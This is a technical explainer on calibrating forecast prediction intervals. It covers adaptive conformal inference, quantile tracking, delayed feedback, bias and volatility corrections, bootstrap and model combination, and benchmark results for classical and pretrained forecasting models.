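Dividing by the recent average error keeps the longest horizons, which have the largest errors, from dominating the score. That average includes only errors the forecaster would already have known at the time. The prediction set contains every future path whose score is below a threshold. The threshold is computed from past scores, weighted by how similar their conditions were to current ones.

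This set limits the average score over the whole path, whereas a band limits the error in each month. Suppose a forecast covers 12 months, the errors are normal and independent, and their typical sizes are known exactly. The 95% threshold is then an average score of about 1.75. The set includes a path that is 4.5 typical errors off in one month and exactly right in the other eleven, but excludes a path that is 1.4 typical errors off in every month. A band with a half-width of 2.87 typical errors would exclude the first path and include the second. A warehouse that can't exceed its capacity in any month needs the band, but the average score suits a planner who cares more about the total error over the year.

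In simulations and on wind power and bike rental data, He and Yang's methods came closer to nominal coverage than the alternatives under different conditions, with competitive interval widths. Their theory assumes a stationary series, so it doesn't apply to a series with a lasting change in trend.

Whole-path sets use up data faster than single-horizon intervals, because each origin gives only one score, and the forecaster learns it only after the whole path has passed. The 11 Manning forecasts give 11 path scores, which is enough for an 80% set based on the 10th smallest, but a 95% set needs at least 19. With origins 180 days apart, collecting eight more would take about four more years.

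## Updating intervals as new observations arrive

Split conformal prediction sets an interval's width from a list of past errors, so it gives the right coverage only while new errors resemble old ones. Suppose a forecaster has 250 one-day errors that are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A 90% interval then extends 1.64 on either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation of new errors doubles, that interval covers only 59% of new values.

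Replacing the oldest error with the newest one each day restores coverage slowly. Coverage is about 63% after 25 days and 81% after 125 days, and it returns to 90% only when all the old errors have left the list. A miss rate of 41% is obvious within a few weeks, so the forecaster could have acted much sooner.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed using the misses themselves to adjust the interval. Their method keeps a working miss rate, α(t), which usually starts at the nominal miss rate α. The half-width at step t is the 1 − α(t) percentile of the recent absolute errors. When the actual value arrives, the working rate changes:

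α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, γ is the step size, and α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. With γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits offset one miss, so the working rate stays level only if one forecast in ten misses.

Suppose the standard deviation has just doubled and three values in a row fall outside their intervals. The correct half-width is now 3.29.

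| | Working rate | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Before the misses | 0.100 | 1.64 |
| After one miss | 0.055 | 1.92 |
| After two misses | 0.010 | 2.58 |
| After three misses | −0.035 | Infinite |

Two misses raise coverage from 59% to about 80%. A third miss takes the working rate below zero. The rule then requires a percentile above the 100th, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. The next seven intervals are all infinite and therefore hits, and these seven hits bring the rate back to zero. A working rate above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses.

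Gibbs and Candès tested the method on 90% intervals for the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ set to 0.005 and a list of the latest 1,250 errors. They measured coverage over stretches of 500 trading days. With the working rate fixed at 0.1, coverage drifted far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the updates, coverage stayed within the range expected if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. They plotted four stocks in the main paper, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

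That test divided each error by the model's predicted volatility. With raw errors, coverage varied much more, even with the updates. The method therefore works best when the errors are already on a roughly stable scale.

### What the guarantee covers

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

α(T + 1) = α(1) + γ × (αT − number of misses)

The working rate can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ. Once it is below zero, the interval is infinite, the next value is a hit and the rate rises. Once it is above 1, the interval is empty and the rate falls. The number of misses therefore can't stray far from αT:

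|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any series and any forecasting model, however bad. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the bound is 19/T, so the miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 10% after 1,900 forecasts, or about five years of daily ones. With γ at 0.005, the same guarantee takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years. In practice, the miss rate is usually much closer to 10% than the bound requires, because the bound allows for the worst possible series.

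The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run, not to any particular month, and it doesn't ensure that the intervals are a useful width. As Podkopaev and colleagues point out, a forecaster could meet a 90% target by randomly issuing an empty interval 10% of the time and one that spans every possible value the rest of the time.

Gibbs and Candès also studied coverage at a single step, for a series that moves between hidden states. If past errors describe the shape of new ones well, the average squared gap between the actual and nominal miss rates is at most about

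d/γ + γ/2

where d is the average change per step in the ideal working rate. The first term is the cost of reacting late and the second is the cost of reacting to chance. Their sum is smallest when γ = √(2d). A forecaster doesn't know d, so this gives no direct way to pick γ, but it does show that faster-changing series need larger steps.

### Too small and too large

The table shows the trade-off for a 90% interval. It assumes normal errors and a long, fixed error list, so only the working rate adapts. The third column follows the average path of the working rate after the standard deviation doubles. The last column gives the range within one standard deviation of the usual working rate when nothing changes and the correct half-width is 1.64.

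| Step size γ | Change after a miss | Steps until coverage is back to 85% | Typical half-width in a stable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0009 | About 510 | 1.61 to 1.68 |
| 0.005 | −0.0045 | About 100 | 1.58 to 1.72 |
| 0.05 | −0.045 | About 10 | 1.45 to 1.94 |

Larger steps soon make the intervals unusable. With γ at 0.2, a single miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next four intervals are infinitely wide. Ten hits in a row raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which gives an interval that covers only 70% of values. Average coverage is still close to 90%, so a forecaster who checks only the average won't notice the problem.

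Podkopaev and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 2,000 observations in which the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed twice. Very small steps left average coverage well below 90%. Very large steps made the intervals too wide on average and caused them to alternate between too narrow and too wide.

### Updating the width directly

Infinite and empty intervals arise because the method adjusts a percentile. A simpler rule changes the half-width s itself:

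s(t + 1) = s(t) + η × (miss(t) − α)

If a shop sets η at 10 items, a miss widens its 90% interval by 9 items on each side and a hit narrows it by 1. Each update is a gradient descent step that reduces the pinball loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the half-width equals the 90th percentile of the errors. Cho and Matteson call this method quantile tracking. The long-run guarantee still holds if the errors have an upper limit, but η is now in the units of the series. A step of 10 items is sensible for a shop that sells 500 items a day but negligible for a warehouse that ships 500,000.

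The scale-free version divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared values of (miss − α). At 90% coverage, the squared values average 0.09, so the divisor is about 0.3√t. A miss after 100 forecasts widens the interval by about 0.3η, and a miss after 10,000 widens it by about 0.03η. The steps therefore become small in a long-running system, even though it may still need to respond to something new. This probably explains why the scale-free version had the lowest coverage of the three adaptive methods on the stock prices that Podkopaev and colleagues forecast with Prophet.

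#### Betting instead of a step size

Podkopaev and colleagues removed the step size by treating each update as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1. At every step, the half-width is the amount staked:

half-width = betting fraction × wealth

After t forecasts, the betting fraction is (misses − αt)/(t + 1), which is positive when there have been more misses than expected. Wealth rises by 0.9 times the half-width after a miss and falls by 0.1 times the half-width after a hit.

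The half-width starts at zero. If the first four values all miss, the next half-widths are 0.45, 0.84, 1.46 and 2.50. Each further miss multiplies the half-width by about 1.7, so if the misses continue, it passes 50 at the eleventh forecast. No one has to specify the scale of the errors, which is convenient for a company that has thousands of series or a separate half-width to tune at each horizon.

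The betting method's drawback is slightly low coverage, about 88% against a target of 90% in the simulations with two changes. Its average coverage and width matched those of gradient descent with a well-chosen step, and its width changed much less abruptly from one forecast to the next.

In forecasts of New South Wales electricity demand one to five steps ahead, all three methods covered between 88.9% and 90.1% of values at every horizon, and their average interval widths differed by about 10% at most. At five steps, the scale-free version covered too little or too much for long stretches.

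### Control-style updates and correlated errors

Engineers often steer a machine with three signals: the current error, the accumulated error and a prediction of the next one. Conformal PID control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this idea to intervals. Wang and Girolimetto write the half-width as the sum of three terms:

- The tracking term is the gradient rule above.
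- The integral term depends on the total number of excess misses. If 35 of 200 forecasts missed when 20 should have, the excess is 15, and the interval stays wider even if the latest few values were hits. The term grows steeply as the excess becomes large, which keeps long-run coverage on target.
- The forecast term predicts the next error from past ones. If errors are always larger on Mondays, this term can widen Monday's interval before any miss happens.

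Xiaoqian Wang and Rob Hyndman designed AcMCP, a version for forecasts several steps ahead. In a random walk, the error of a three-day forecast is the sum of three daily shocks. Forecasts made on consecutive days share two of those shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 2/3. More generally, the errors of good h-step forecasts are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. AcMCP models both this correlation and the link between errors at different horizons from the same origin to predict part of the next error.

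AcMCP should help most when the point forecasts leave some pattern in their errors. If they already used all the available information, nothing known at the origin would help predict whether they would be too high or too low. The latest known three-day error, for example, comes from a forecast made three days ago and shares no shocks with the error of today's forecast.

Wang and Girolimetto compared these methods on their New South Wales electricity prices, using a 90% coverage target and errors from the latest two days. The table gives interval scores, where lower is better.

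| Minutes ahead | Split conformal | Adaptive conformal (γ = 0.005) | PID | AcMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.8 | 56.4 |
| 30 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.1 | 81.8 |
| 45 | 99.2 | 106.7 | 110.3 | 101.2 |
| 60 | 118.2 | 128.9 | 147.3 | 121.4 |

PID did best at 15 minutes, where its average interval was 32% narrower than that of split conformal prediction, and worst at 60 minutes. Its forecast term was a naive forecast, which is useful when the latest known error is 15 minutes old and much less so when it is an hour old. AcMCP had the narrowest intervals at the two longer horizons, but its coverage was slightly low, at about 89%, and its scores there were slightly worse than those of split conformal prediction. The error list was already refreshed every two days, which left little for the adaptive updates to correct.

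*Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) starts from the values that an online method such as adaptive conformal inference gives for each horizon, then optimises them jointly while keeping that method's long-run coverage guarantee.

### When the outcome arrives late

Gibbs and Candès assumed that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and listed delayed outcomes as an open problem. A shop that forecasts 30 days ahead every day is always waiting for the outcomes of 30 forecasts. It can handle this delay in two ways, which fail in different ways.

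Each day, the shop adjusts its current working rate using the result that has just arrived. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors doubles and γ is 0.05. For the next 30 days, every result comes from an interval issued before the change, and about 12 of the 30 miss. Over those 30 days, the working rate falls by about 0.45, to −0.35, although the first three misses would have been enough. The shop then needs 70 hits to bring the rate back to zero, so its intervals stay infinitely wide for at least three months. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes the same overshoot, and its experiments with delayed outcomes cap the step size at 1/12 on one dataset and 1/30 on another.

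*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a rule in which each result updates only the working rate that produced it. With a 30-day horizon, this creates 30 separate sequences that take turns, each updated once every 30 days. A sequence never has more than one result outstanding, so its corrections can't pile up. But the ten updates that bring coverage back to 85% in the earlier table would take 300 days, although regularly refreshing the error list would speed this up.

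The guarantee is also weaker at longer horizons. El Halabi and Brandt's bound on the gap between the long-run miss rate and α is 30 times as large for this shop's 30-day forecasts as for one-day forecasts. With γ at 0.05, guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of 10% takes 380 daily forecasts at a one-day horizon and 11,400, or 31 years of them, at a 30-day horizon.

El Halabi and Brandt's formula for the best step size uses the change in the ideal working rate over the whole delay, so it recommends larger steps at longer horizons. That would be dangerous for a forecaster who updates the latest rate, because a long delay then calls for smaller steps. A forecaster therefore needs to know which rule a program uses before copying a step size. Wang and Girolimetto's package, for example, updates the latest rate, and they note that nobody has established a long-run guarantee for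 this rule at horizons beyond one step.

Updating the width directly avoids part of the problem. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies delayed gradient steps to weather forecasts issued from 2022 to 2024 and proves that the miss rate differs from α by at most

(b + τη) / (ηT)

where b is the range of possible values and τ is the delay. Suppose temperatures span 40 degrees and η is half a degree. After three years of daily forecasts, the bound is 7.4 points at a one-day horizon and 8.2 points at a ten-day horizon, so the delay adds little.

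The effect of a delay also depends on how long the errors stay correlated. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory of the errors, which is the time their correlation takes to fall to about 0.37. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.95, the memory is 19.5 days. The correlation is still 0.60 after a 10-day delay but only 0.13 after 40 days, when a recent miss is little help in predicting the error of the current forecast. In simulations with delays from 1 to 40 steps, this ratio explained interval scores much better than the delay alone when the errors were correlated. It was less useful when only the size of the errors was correlated.

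Infrequent forecasts provide even less data for updating the intervals. The Peyton Manning example has one forecast every 180 days, which gives about two updates a year at each horizon.

### A benchmark on monthly sales

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight kinds of interval on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. An automatically chosen ARIMA model made the point forecasts for the next 12 months, and the target was 90% coverage.

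| Method | How it sets the width | Reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, separate for each month ahead | Ranked past errors at that horizon | Yes |
| ARIMA's own interval | Normal distribution | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Working miss rate | Yes |
| AcMCP | Control terms plus predicted error | Yes |
| Global conformal | Errors of other series, for the whole 12-month path | Yes |
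| Nixtla's conformal intervals | Errors from several past windows | No |
| EnbPI | Errors of an ensemble of models | No |
| SPCI | Predicted percentiles of the next error | No, the lowest |

Sabashvili reports coverage in a chart and compares efficiency by ranking interval scores, without listing the widths. In the initial test, the top three methods were split conformal prediction, ARIMA's own interval and adaptive conformal inference, which did not differ significantly. On a larger set of series, they ranked first, second and third, respectively.

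This is a fair test of default settings on short monthly series, but adaptive methods can change little over so few observations. With a step size of 0.005, two years of monthly hits would raise the working rate only from 0.10 to 0.112, so the adaptive interval would hardly differ from the fixed one. The ranking is also less informative because the methods relied on two different software libraries for their ARIMA forecasts, and because the global method had to cover all 12 months at once, which requires much wider intervals. Sabashvili averaged coverage over the 12 horizons, so the results can't show whether any method's intervals were too narrow at one month and too wide at twelve.

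ARIMA's own interval is an exception to the general pattern of under-coverage. Correcting an interval that already has good coverage can make it slightly worse.

### Correcting a persistent bias

The symmetric intervals above stay centred on the point forecast. If a model's forecasts are consistently 4 units too low, these intervals can restore coverage only by widening on both sides, even though every miss is above the interval.

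Lade, Sai Krishna J. and Kumar (2026) add a correction for this in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*. For each horizon, they keep a running average of the signed errors, giving each new error a weight of 5%. If the average is large enough compared with the usual scatter of the errors, they shift the centre of the interval by the average and measure past errors from the new centre. Otherwise they leave the interval alone.

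In one simulation, a regression model was trained on 500 observations and never retrained. The level of the series later jumped by 5, after which the model's errors averaged 3.99 with a standard deviation of 1.03. Adaptive conformal inference reached 90% coverage with an average interval width of 8.67. A bias-corrected version reached the same coverage with a width of 5.50, and a forecaster who knew the bias exactly would have needed a width of only 3.43.

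When the level and the volatility both jumped, the correction improved the regression model's interval score by 32%. It did not help a random-walk model, which starts each forecast from the latest value and so adjusts to a jump without the correction.

On three real datasets, the corrected intervals scored worse:

| Dataset | Uncorrected score | Corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 4.30 | 4.55 | 6% worse |
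| Transformer oil temperature | 11.33 | 12.19 | 8% worse |
| Air temperature | 8.84 | 10.18 | 15% worse |

The scores got worse on all three datasets. Lade and colleagues call these results neutral because the differences were not statistically significant and the series had no clear jump, but eight runs per dataset are too few to detect a modest loss. The method has not yet improved scores on real data.

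The correction may suit Prophet, because its curve can stay on one side of the data for weeks. However, the running average covers about 39 steps, so the correction would help with a lasting gap but not with one that closes within days. At a 30-day horizon, the average would also start to reflect the gap 30 days late. Using signed errors to set the upper and lower limits separately is simpler and also shifts the interval.

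### Correcting for changing volatility

Adaptive conformal inference and gradient steps count misses and ignore their size. A value just outside the interval widens the next one by exactly as much as a value five times as far from the forecast. Cho and Matteson's volatility-corrected intervals use the size of each error. They start from the spread that the forecasting model reports and multiply it by a factor s, which follows a GARCH model, a standard model of changing volatility in finance:

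s²(t) = ω + a × e²(t − 1) + b × s²(t − 1)

One way to update the intervals is to multiply the model's reported spread by a factor s, and to recompute s after each observation as √(ω + ae² + bs²). Here e is the latest error divided by the reported spread, and ω, a and b are estimated parameters. If ω = 0.05, a = 0.1, b = 0.85 and s is currently 1, then e = 1.7 raises s to 1.09, while e = 5 raises it to 1.84.

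Cho and Matteson tested the method on 80% intervals from the same three pretrained models and four series as before. The table shows how far local coverage typically was from 80%, in percentage points, for one of the models, Chronos. Local coverage is measured over windows of 100 forecasts. Each cell gives the result for forecasts one to four steps ahead, then for nine to sixteen steps ahead. As before, a perfect interval would score about 4.

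| Series | Chronos's own interval | Adaptive conformal | Gradient steps | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.9 → 9.2 | 10.0 → 10.6 | 9.6 → 9.9 | 5.1 → 8.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 8.9 → 14.7 | 19.2 → 21.0 | 17.7 → 18.8 | 6.2 → 11.6 |
| New York electricity demand | 8.0 → 8.5 | 15.4 → 17.3 | 11.9 → 12.5 | 5.7 → 7.6 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 8.0 → 9.7 | 15.7 → 17.4 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 6.4 → 9.8 |

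Adaptive conformal inference met its long-run coverage target, with average coverage between 78.8% and 80.4% on every series, but its local coverage was worse than that of the intervals it was meant to improve. This is likely because widths taken from past errors lose the variation in the model's own widths, and a step size of 0.005 adjusts the intervals too slowly to restore it. Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes, but none consistently came close to the volatility correction.

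The better local coverage didn't always require wider intervals. At one to four steps ahead, the corrected intervals were 24% narrower than the adaptive ones for the river and 18% narrower for electricity demand, but 7% wider for bike rentals.

The advantage shrinks with the horizon because a GARCH forecast returns to the average volatility. A forecast eight steps ahead still includes 70% of the extra variance from a recent shock if a + b is 0.95, but only 8% if a + b is 0.7. Cho and Matteson report that the correction weakens beyond four to eight steps and is more fragile for 95% intervals, which depend on the tails of the error distribution.

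The method also gives up the guarantee that holds for any series. Cho and Matteson assume a particular model of volatility, and their intervals can be wrong if it doesn't fit. They estimate that model separately at each horizon from 256 past errors. A business that forecasts daily collects that many in under a year at short horizons, but one that forecasts monthly would need 21 years.

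## Changing the model that produces the interval

Recalibration with past errors needs many past forecasts, and most versions leave the point forecast unchanged. A forecaster can instead change the model so that its own interval accounts for more sources of uncertainty. The changes differ in which source they add.

| Change | Uncertainty it restores | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian sampling in Prophet | Level, slope, seasonal pattern and noise level | Noise that persists from day to day |
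| Looser prior on slope changes | Future changes of trend | Errors in the first few weeks |
| Bootstrap with refitting | Parameter estimates and the shape of the errors | A wrong model |
| Bagging, model averaging and wide combinations | Choice of model | Models that nobody included |
| Noise that varies by weekday or season | Differences in spread between dates | Growth of errors with the horizon |
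| Pretrained forecasting models | Whatever caused misses in the training series | Changes unlike those in the training series |

### Sampling Prophet's parameters

Prophet's default interval treats the fitted level, slope and seasonal pattern as exact. Full Bayesian sampling removes that assumption, and the gain depends mostly on the number of observations in the history. With two years of daily data and independent noise, estimation error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval by only about one percentage point, so sampling can't restore much. With two years of weekly data, there are only 104 observations to estimate 22 coefficients. Coverage is then about 89%, and sampling should recover most of the loss.

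Sampling also widens the simulated trend. For the shop whose slope changed once in two years, by 0.5, the default fit gives a λ (the average size of a change) of only 0.02. With candidates 23 days apart, the data hardly constrain any one of them, so the other 24 sampled changes stay close to the prior's average size of 0.05. λ then rises to roughly

(0.5 + 24 × 0.05) / 25 ≈ 0.07

The standard deviation of the simulated trend a year ahead rises from 0.03 to about 0.10, which happens to match the size of past changes. A series whose trend never changed would get a λ of about 0.05 from the same prior. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, its interval a year ahead would be about 75% wider than necessary. Sampling therefore makes the choice of prior more important.

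Sampling also makes rolling-origin evaluation slow, because the evaluation repeats it at every origin.

### Loosening the prior on slope changes

Raising Prophet's `changepoint_prior_scale` lets the fitted trend bend more, so Prophet simulates larger future bends. The interval widens almost entirely at long horizons because the variance of the simulated trend grows with the cube of the horizon. The table shows the effect when a looser prior triples λ from 0.05 to 0.15, for two years of daily data, 25 candidate changepoints and a noise standard deviation of 0.05.

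| Days ahead | Increase in interval width |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% |
| 91 | 12% |
| 182 | 63% |
| 365 | 153% |

This repair suits intervals whose coverage starts near nominal and falls over several months. It does little for intervals that are too narrow from the first day, and can make them narrower because a more flexible trend follows the data more closely and leaves smaller residuals. The setting also changes the point forecast. Loosening the prior to widen next year's interval may worsen the estimate of the current slope, so it is safer to choose the value by interval score at the horizon that matters.

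### Refitting the model to simulated histories

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To include parameter uncertainty in a forecast interval, the forecaster can take these steps:

1. Fit the model and keep its residuals.
2. Build an artificial history by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted model.
3. Refit the model to the artificial history, which gives slightly different parameters.
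4. Simulate a future from the end of the real data, using the new parameters and newly drawn residuals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and take percentiles for each date.

In the earlier example of a random walk with drift, with 50 observations and a horizon of 40 steps, ignoring the error in the estimated drift reduced the coverage of a 95% interval to about 85%. Each refit in step 3 gives a different drift estimate, and the spread of these estimates restores the missing width.

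Many programs skip steps 2 and 3. They draw future errors from the residuals but keep the fitted parameters, which accounts only for skewed or heavy-tailed errors. Free Range Stats' *Forecast Combination* (2016), by Peter Ellis, tested this method on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. Resampling lowered the coverage of 95% intervals from 90% to 88% for exponential smoothing and from 88% to 86% for ARIMA. A likely reason is that residuals are smaller than future errors, so drawing from them directly makes the intervals too narrow.

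If the noise persists from one day to the next, drawing residuals one at a time destroys that dependence, and the refits vary too little. Drawing blocks of consecutive residuals preserves most of the dependence.

### Allowing for the choice of model

Bagging extends the bootstrap to model choice. In step 3, the software chooses the form of the model again for each artificial history, instead of only re-estimating its parameters. Suppose the data are a random walk, but half of the artificial histories lead to a mean-reverting model with φ = 0.9 and the rest to a random walk. At 24 steps, a 95% interval from the mean-reverting model alone would cover 64% of values. A 95% interval from all the simulated futures together would cover about 90%, if both models' forecasts have the same centre. The simulated futures must include noise, because the spread of the bagged point forecasts alone shows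 only how much the models disagree.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its probability given the data. A common approximation makes the weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2), where BIC is a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters. If one model's BIC is 2 lower than another's, the weights are 73% and 27%. If it is 10 lower, the better model gets over 99%. Differences of 10 are common with a long history, so averaging is often close to picking a single model. The weighting also relies on one of the candidates being right.

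#### Four ways to combine two intervals

In the earlier example, a shop had two equally plausible models for next Friday's sales, with forecasts of 500 and 560 and a standard deviation of 30 each. The table compares ways of building a 95% interval from the two models.

| Method | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 441 to 559, or 501 to 619 | 72% |
| Average the two lower limits and the two upper limits | 471 to 589 | 83% |
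| Pool the simulated futures of both models | 451 to 609 | 95% |
| Take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit | 441 to 619 | 97.5% |

Averaging the interval limits leaves out most of the disagreement between the models. The classical combination in *Foundation or Formula?* averages its members' percentiles in this way. In a typical simulated scenario, the coverage of its 80% intervals was 8.9 percentage points from nominal, compared with 6.6 points for ARIMA alone.

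#### Ellis's tests on competition data

Ellis's function averages the point forecasts of exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA, and its interval runs from the lower of their two lower limits to the higher of their two upper limits. These are the results for M3.

| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
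| Widest limits of both | 83% | 94% |

With resampled residuals, the combination covered 80% and 92%. A few series had no values inside their intervals because the forecast went wrong early and stayed wrong.

Monthly series supply about 69% of the values in these totals, because M3 has 18-month forecasts for its 1,428 monthly series but only six or eight steps for the others. These different forecast lengths also undermine Ellis's explanation that series with longer forecast periods had higher coverage because intervals widen with the horizon. His plot has one point per series, so it compares monthly series with quarterly and yearly ones and doesn't show how coverage changes with the horizon. In his own simulation on Free Range Statistics, the coverage of automatically chosen ARIMA models fell as the horizon grew.

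Later that year, Ellis (2016) repeated the test on the first M competition, M3 and 1,311 tourism series in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*. The widest limits worked well for 95% intervals on seasonal data and beat either model alone. The 80% intervals for seasonal data covered too much in M3 and the tourism series, and Ellis considers them too conservative for monthly or more frequent data. For non-seasonal series, the intervals were still too narrow at both levels in all three collections.

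Part of the difference between 80% and 95% intervals is arithmetic. When two models disagree clearly and one of them is right, taking the widest limits removes nearly all the misses on one side, which halves the miss rate. A 95% interval then covers 97.5%, and an 80% interval covers 90%. The method also gets worse as the forecaster adds models, because a single bad one can set both limits. In an example from Ellis, combining five methods produced intervals that were far too wide.

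Weighting the models in a combination can reduce this problem. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) describes a method that uses the features of each series to select and weight a subset of models. On M4 data, the method's intervals were significantly better than those of a wide range of benchmarks.

### Noise that depends on the weekday or season

Prophet assumes the same noise on every date. Average coverage can therefore be correct while the intervals for the most variable days cover far too little, as in the earlier example of promotion weeks.

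LinkedIn's forecasting library Greykite fits two models (*Greykite*, 2022). One predicts the expected value, and the other describes the spread of the residuals, which can depend on categories such as the day of the week. *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* (2021) explains that the two are separate because models that estimate the mean and volatility together often need slow maximum-likelihood fitting.

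LinkedIn's *Uncertainty Intervals* describes settings in which the user names the columns that group the residuals. Grouping by hour of the week, for example, gives 168 groups. Greykite fits a normal distribution to the residuals in each group and uses its percentiles as the interval's limits. If a group has fewer than five residuals, Greykite uses a cautious estimate of their spread, near the 98th percentile of the other groups' standard deviations.

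Five is a low threshold, because a 95% interval whose standard deviation is estimated from five independent normal residuals covers only about 88% of values on average. A year of hourly data provides 52 residuals for each hour of the week, enough to raise average coverage above 94%.

Grouping restores the right coverage for each kind of day, but the interval widths still come from residuals, so they are still too narrow and don't by themselves grow with the horizon. Greykite can also run Prophet, but the Prophet options LinkedIn lists for Greykite control only Bayesian sampling and the number of simulated futures, so the noise level stays constant.

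### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a large neural network trained once on a huge collection of series, which a forecaster can then apply to a new series without fitting anything. Many of these models output percentiles directly. Training adjusts the network to reduce the pinball loss of its percentile forecasts for values it has not yet seen, so it learns interval widths from forecast errors instead of residuals. Those errors include the effects of estimation, model choice and changes in the series, at least as they occurred in the training data.

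#### The 2025 calibration study

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained models on six datasets, forecasting 64 steps ahead. It compared the share of actual values below each of nine forecast percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, with the stated share, then averaged the nine gaps. The table gives this error in percentage points. The baselines were automatic ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset.

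| Dataset | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Simulated independent noise | 0.4–1.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

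The pretrained models did well in absolute terms except on patents, where they were overconfident, but their lead over ARIMA is much less convincing. Critics usually say ARIMA's intervals are too narrow, as they were in Ellis's results, but here they were far too wide on every real dataset except patents. They were also about twice the correct width on independent normal noise, which ARIMA can model exactly. Averaged over the four levels that Adler and colleagues checked, intervals of exactly twice the correct width would cover about 25 percentage points too much, and ARIMA's covered 24 points too much. A factor of two on such an easy series suggests a mistake in how they converted ARIMA's variance into percentiles. *Foundation or Formula?* used ARIMA from the same software library, and its 80% intervals covered 79.4% of values on average.

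Adler and colleagues also tested forecasts of 256 steps, more than several of the models can produce at once. These models forecast a block of steps, add it to the history as if it were data, and forecast the next block. All of them were overconfident. The simplest version adds only the median or mean forecast, so the second block does not reflect the uncertainty in the first. Adding many randomly sampled paths gave better calibration than extending each percentile separately. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole period without this step, tended to be even better calibrated.

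#### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

*Foundation or Formula?* tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on 7,200 simulated series that it could not have seen in training. The series came from nine known processes and had histories of 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and each forecast covered 12 steps. Averaged over the processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained between 80.2% and 83.4% of the actual values at each history length. For individual combinations of process and history length, coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. The table gives coverage for five of the processes, averaged over the four lengths.

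| Process | TimesFM-3 | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a fixed mean | 81.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% |
| Wanders, with drift and persistent changes | 70.4% | 70.6% | 61.8% |
| Seasonal pattern that drifts | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% |
| Saturating growth | 84.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Level with one large break | 85.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

All three methods produced intervals that were too narrow on the wandering series, even though ARIMA includes the process that generated it. Forecast errors build up fastest on this kind of series.

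The break was a jump of ten noise standard deviations, 70% of the way through the history. Every classical method covered at least 96.6% of values on these series, because the jump inflated the estimated variance. TimesFM-3 still covered enough, between 82.8% and 88.9%, with intervals about half as wide, and it had the best interval score at every length.

TimesFM-3 was less reliable outside this setting. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, its 80% intervals covered 76.5% of values, compared with 80.1% for the classical combination, although TimesFM-3's percentiles had a slightly better pinball loss overall. In simulated 48-step forecasts, its coverage fell from 78.8% in the first year to 76.0% in the last two, while ARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. On simulated saturating series that had levelled off near 200, its forecasts fell to an average of 128 by the last step.

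TimesFM-3 gives only the 10th to 90th percentiles, so it can't produce a 95% interval without extrapolation. Its licence also doesn't allow commercial use.

### Changing the model, recalibrating or both

Recalibration widens an interval to match past errors, including errors that a better model would avoid. For the five share prices, changing the model is clearly better. Prophet's curve starts far from the latest price, so its interval, once recalibrated to reach 90% coverage one day ahead, has to be about 2.6 times as wide as the interval from a random walk that starts at that price. Five days ahead, it is still about 1.5 times as wide.

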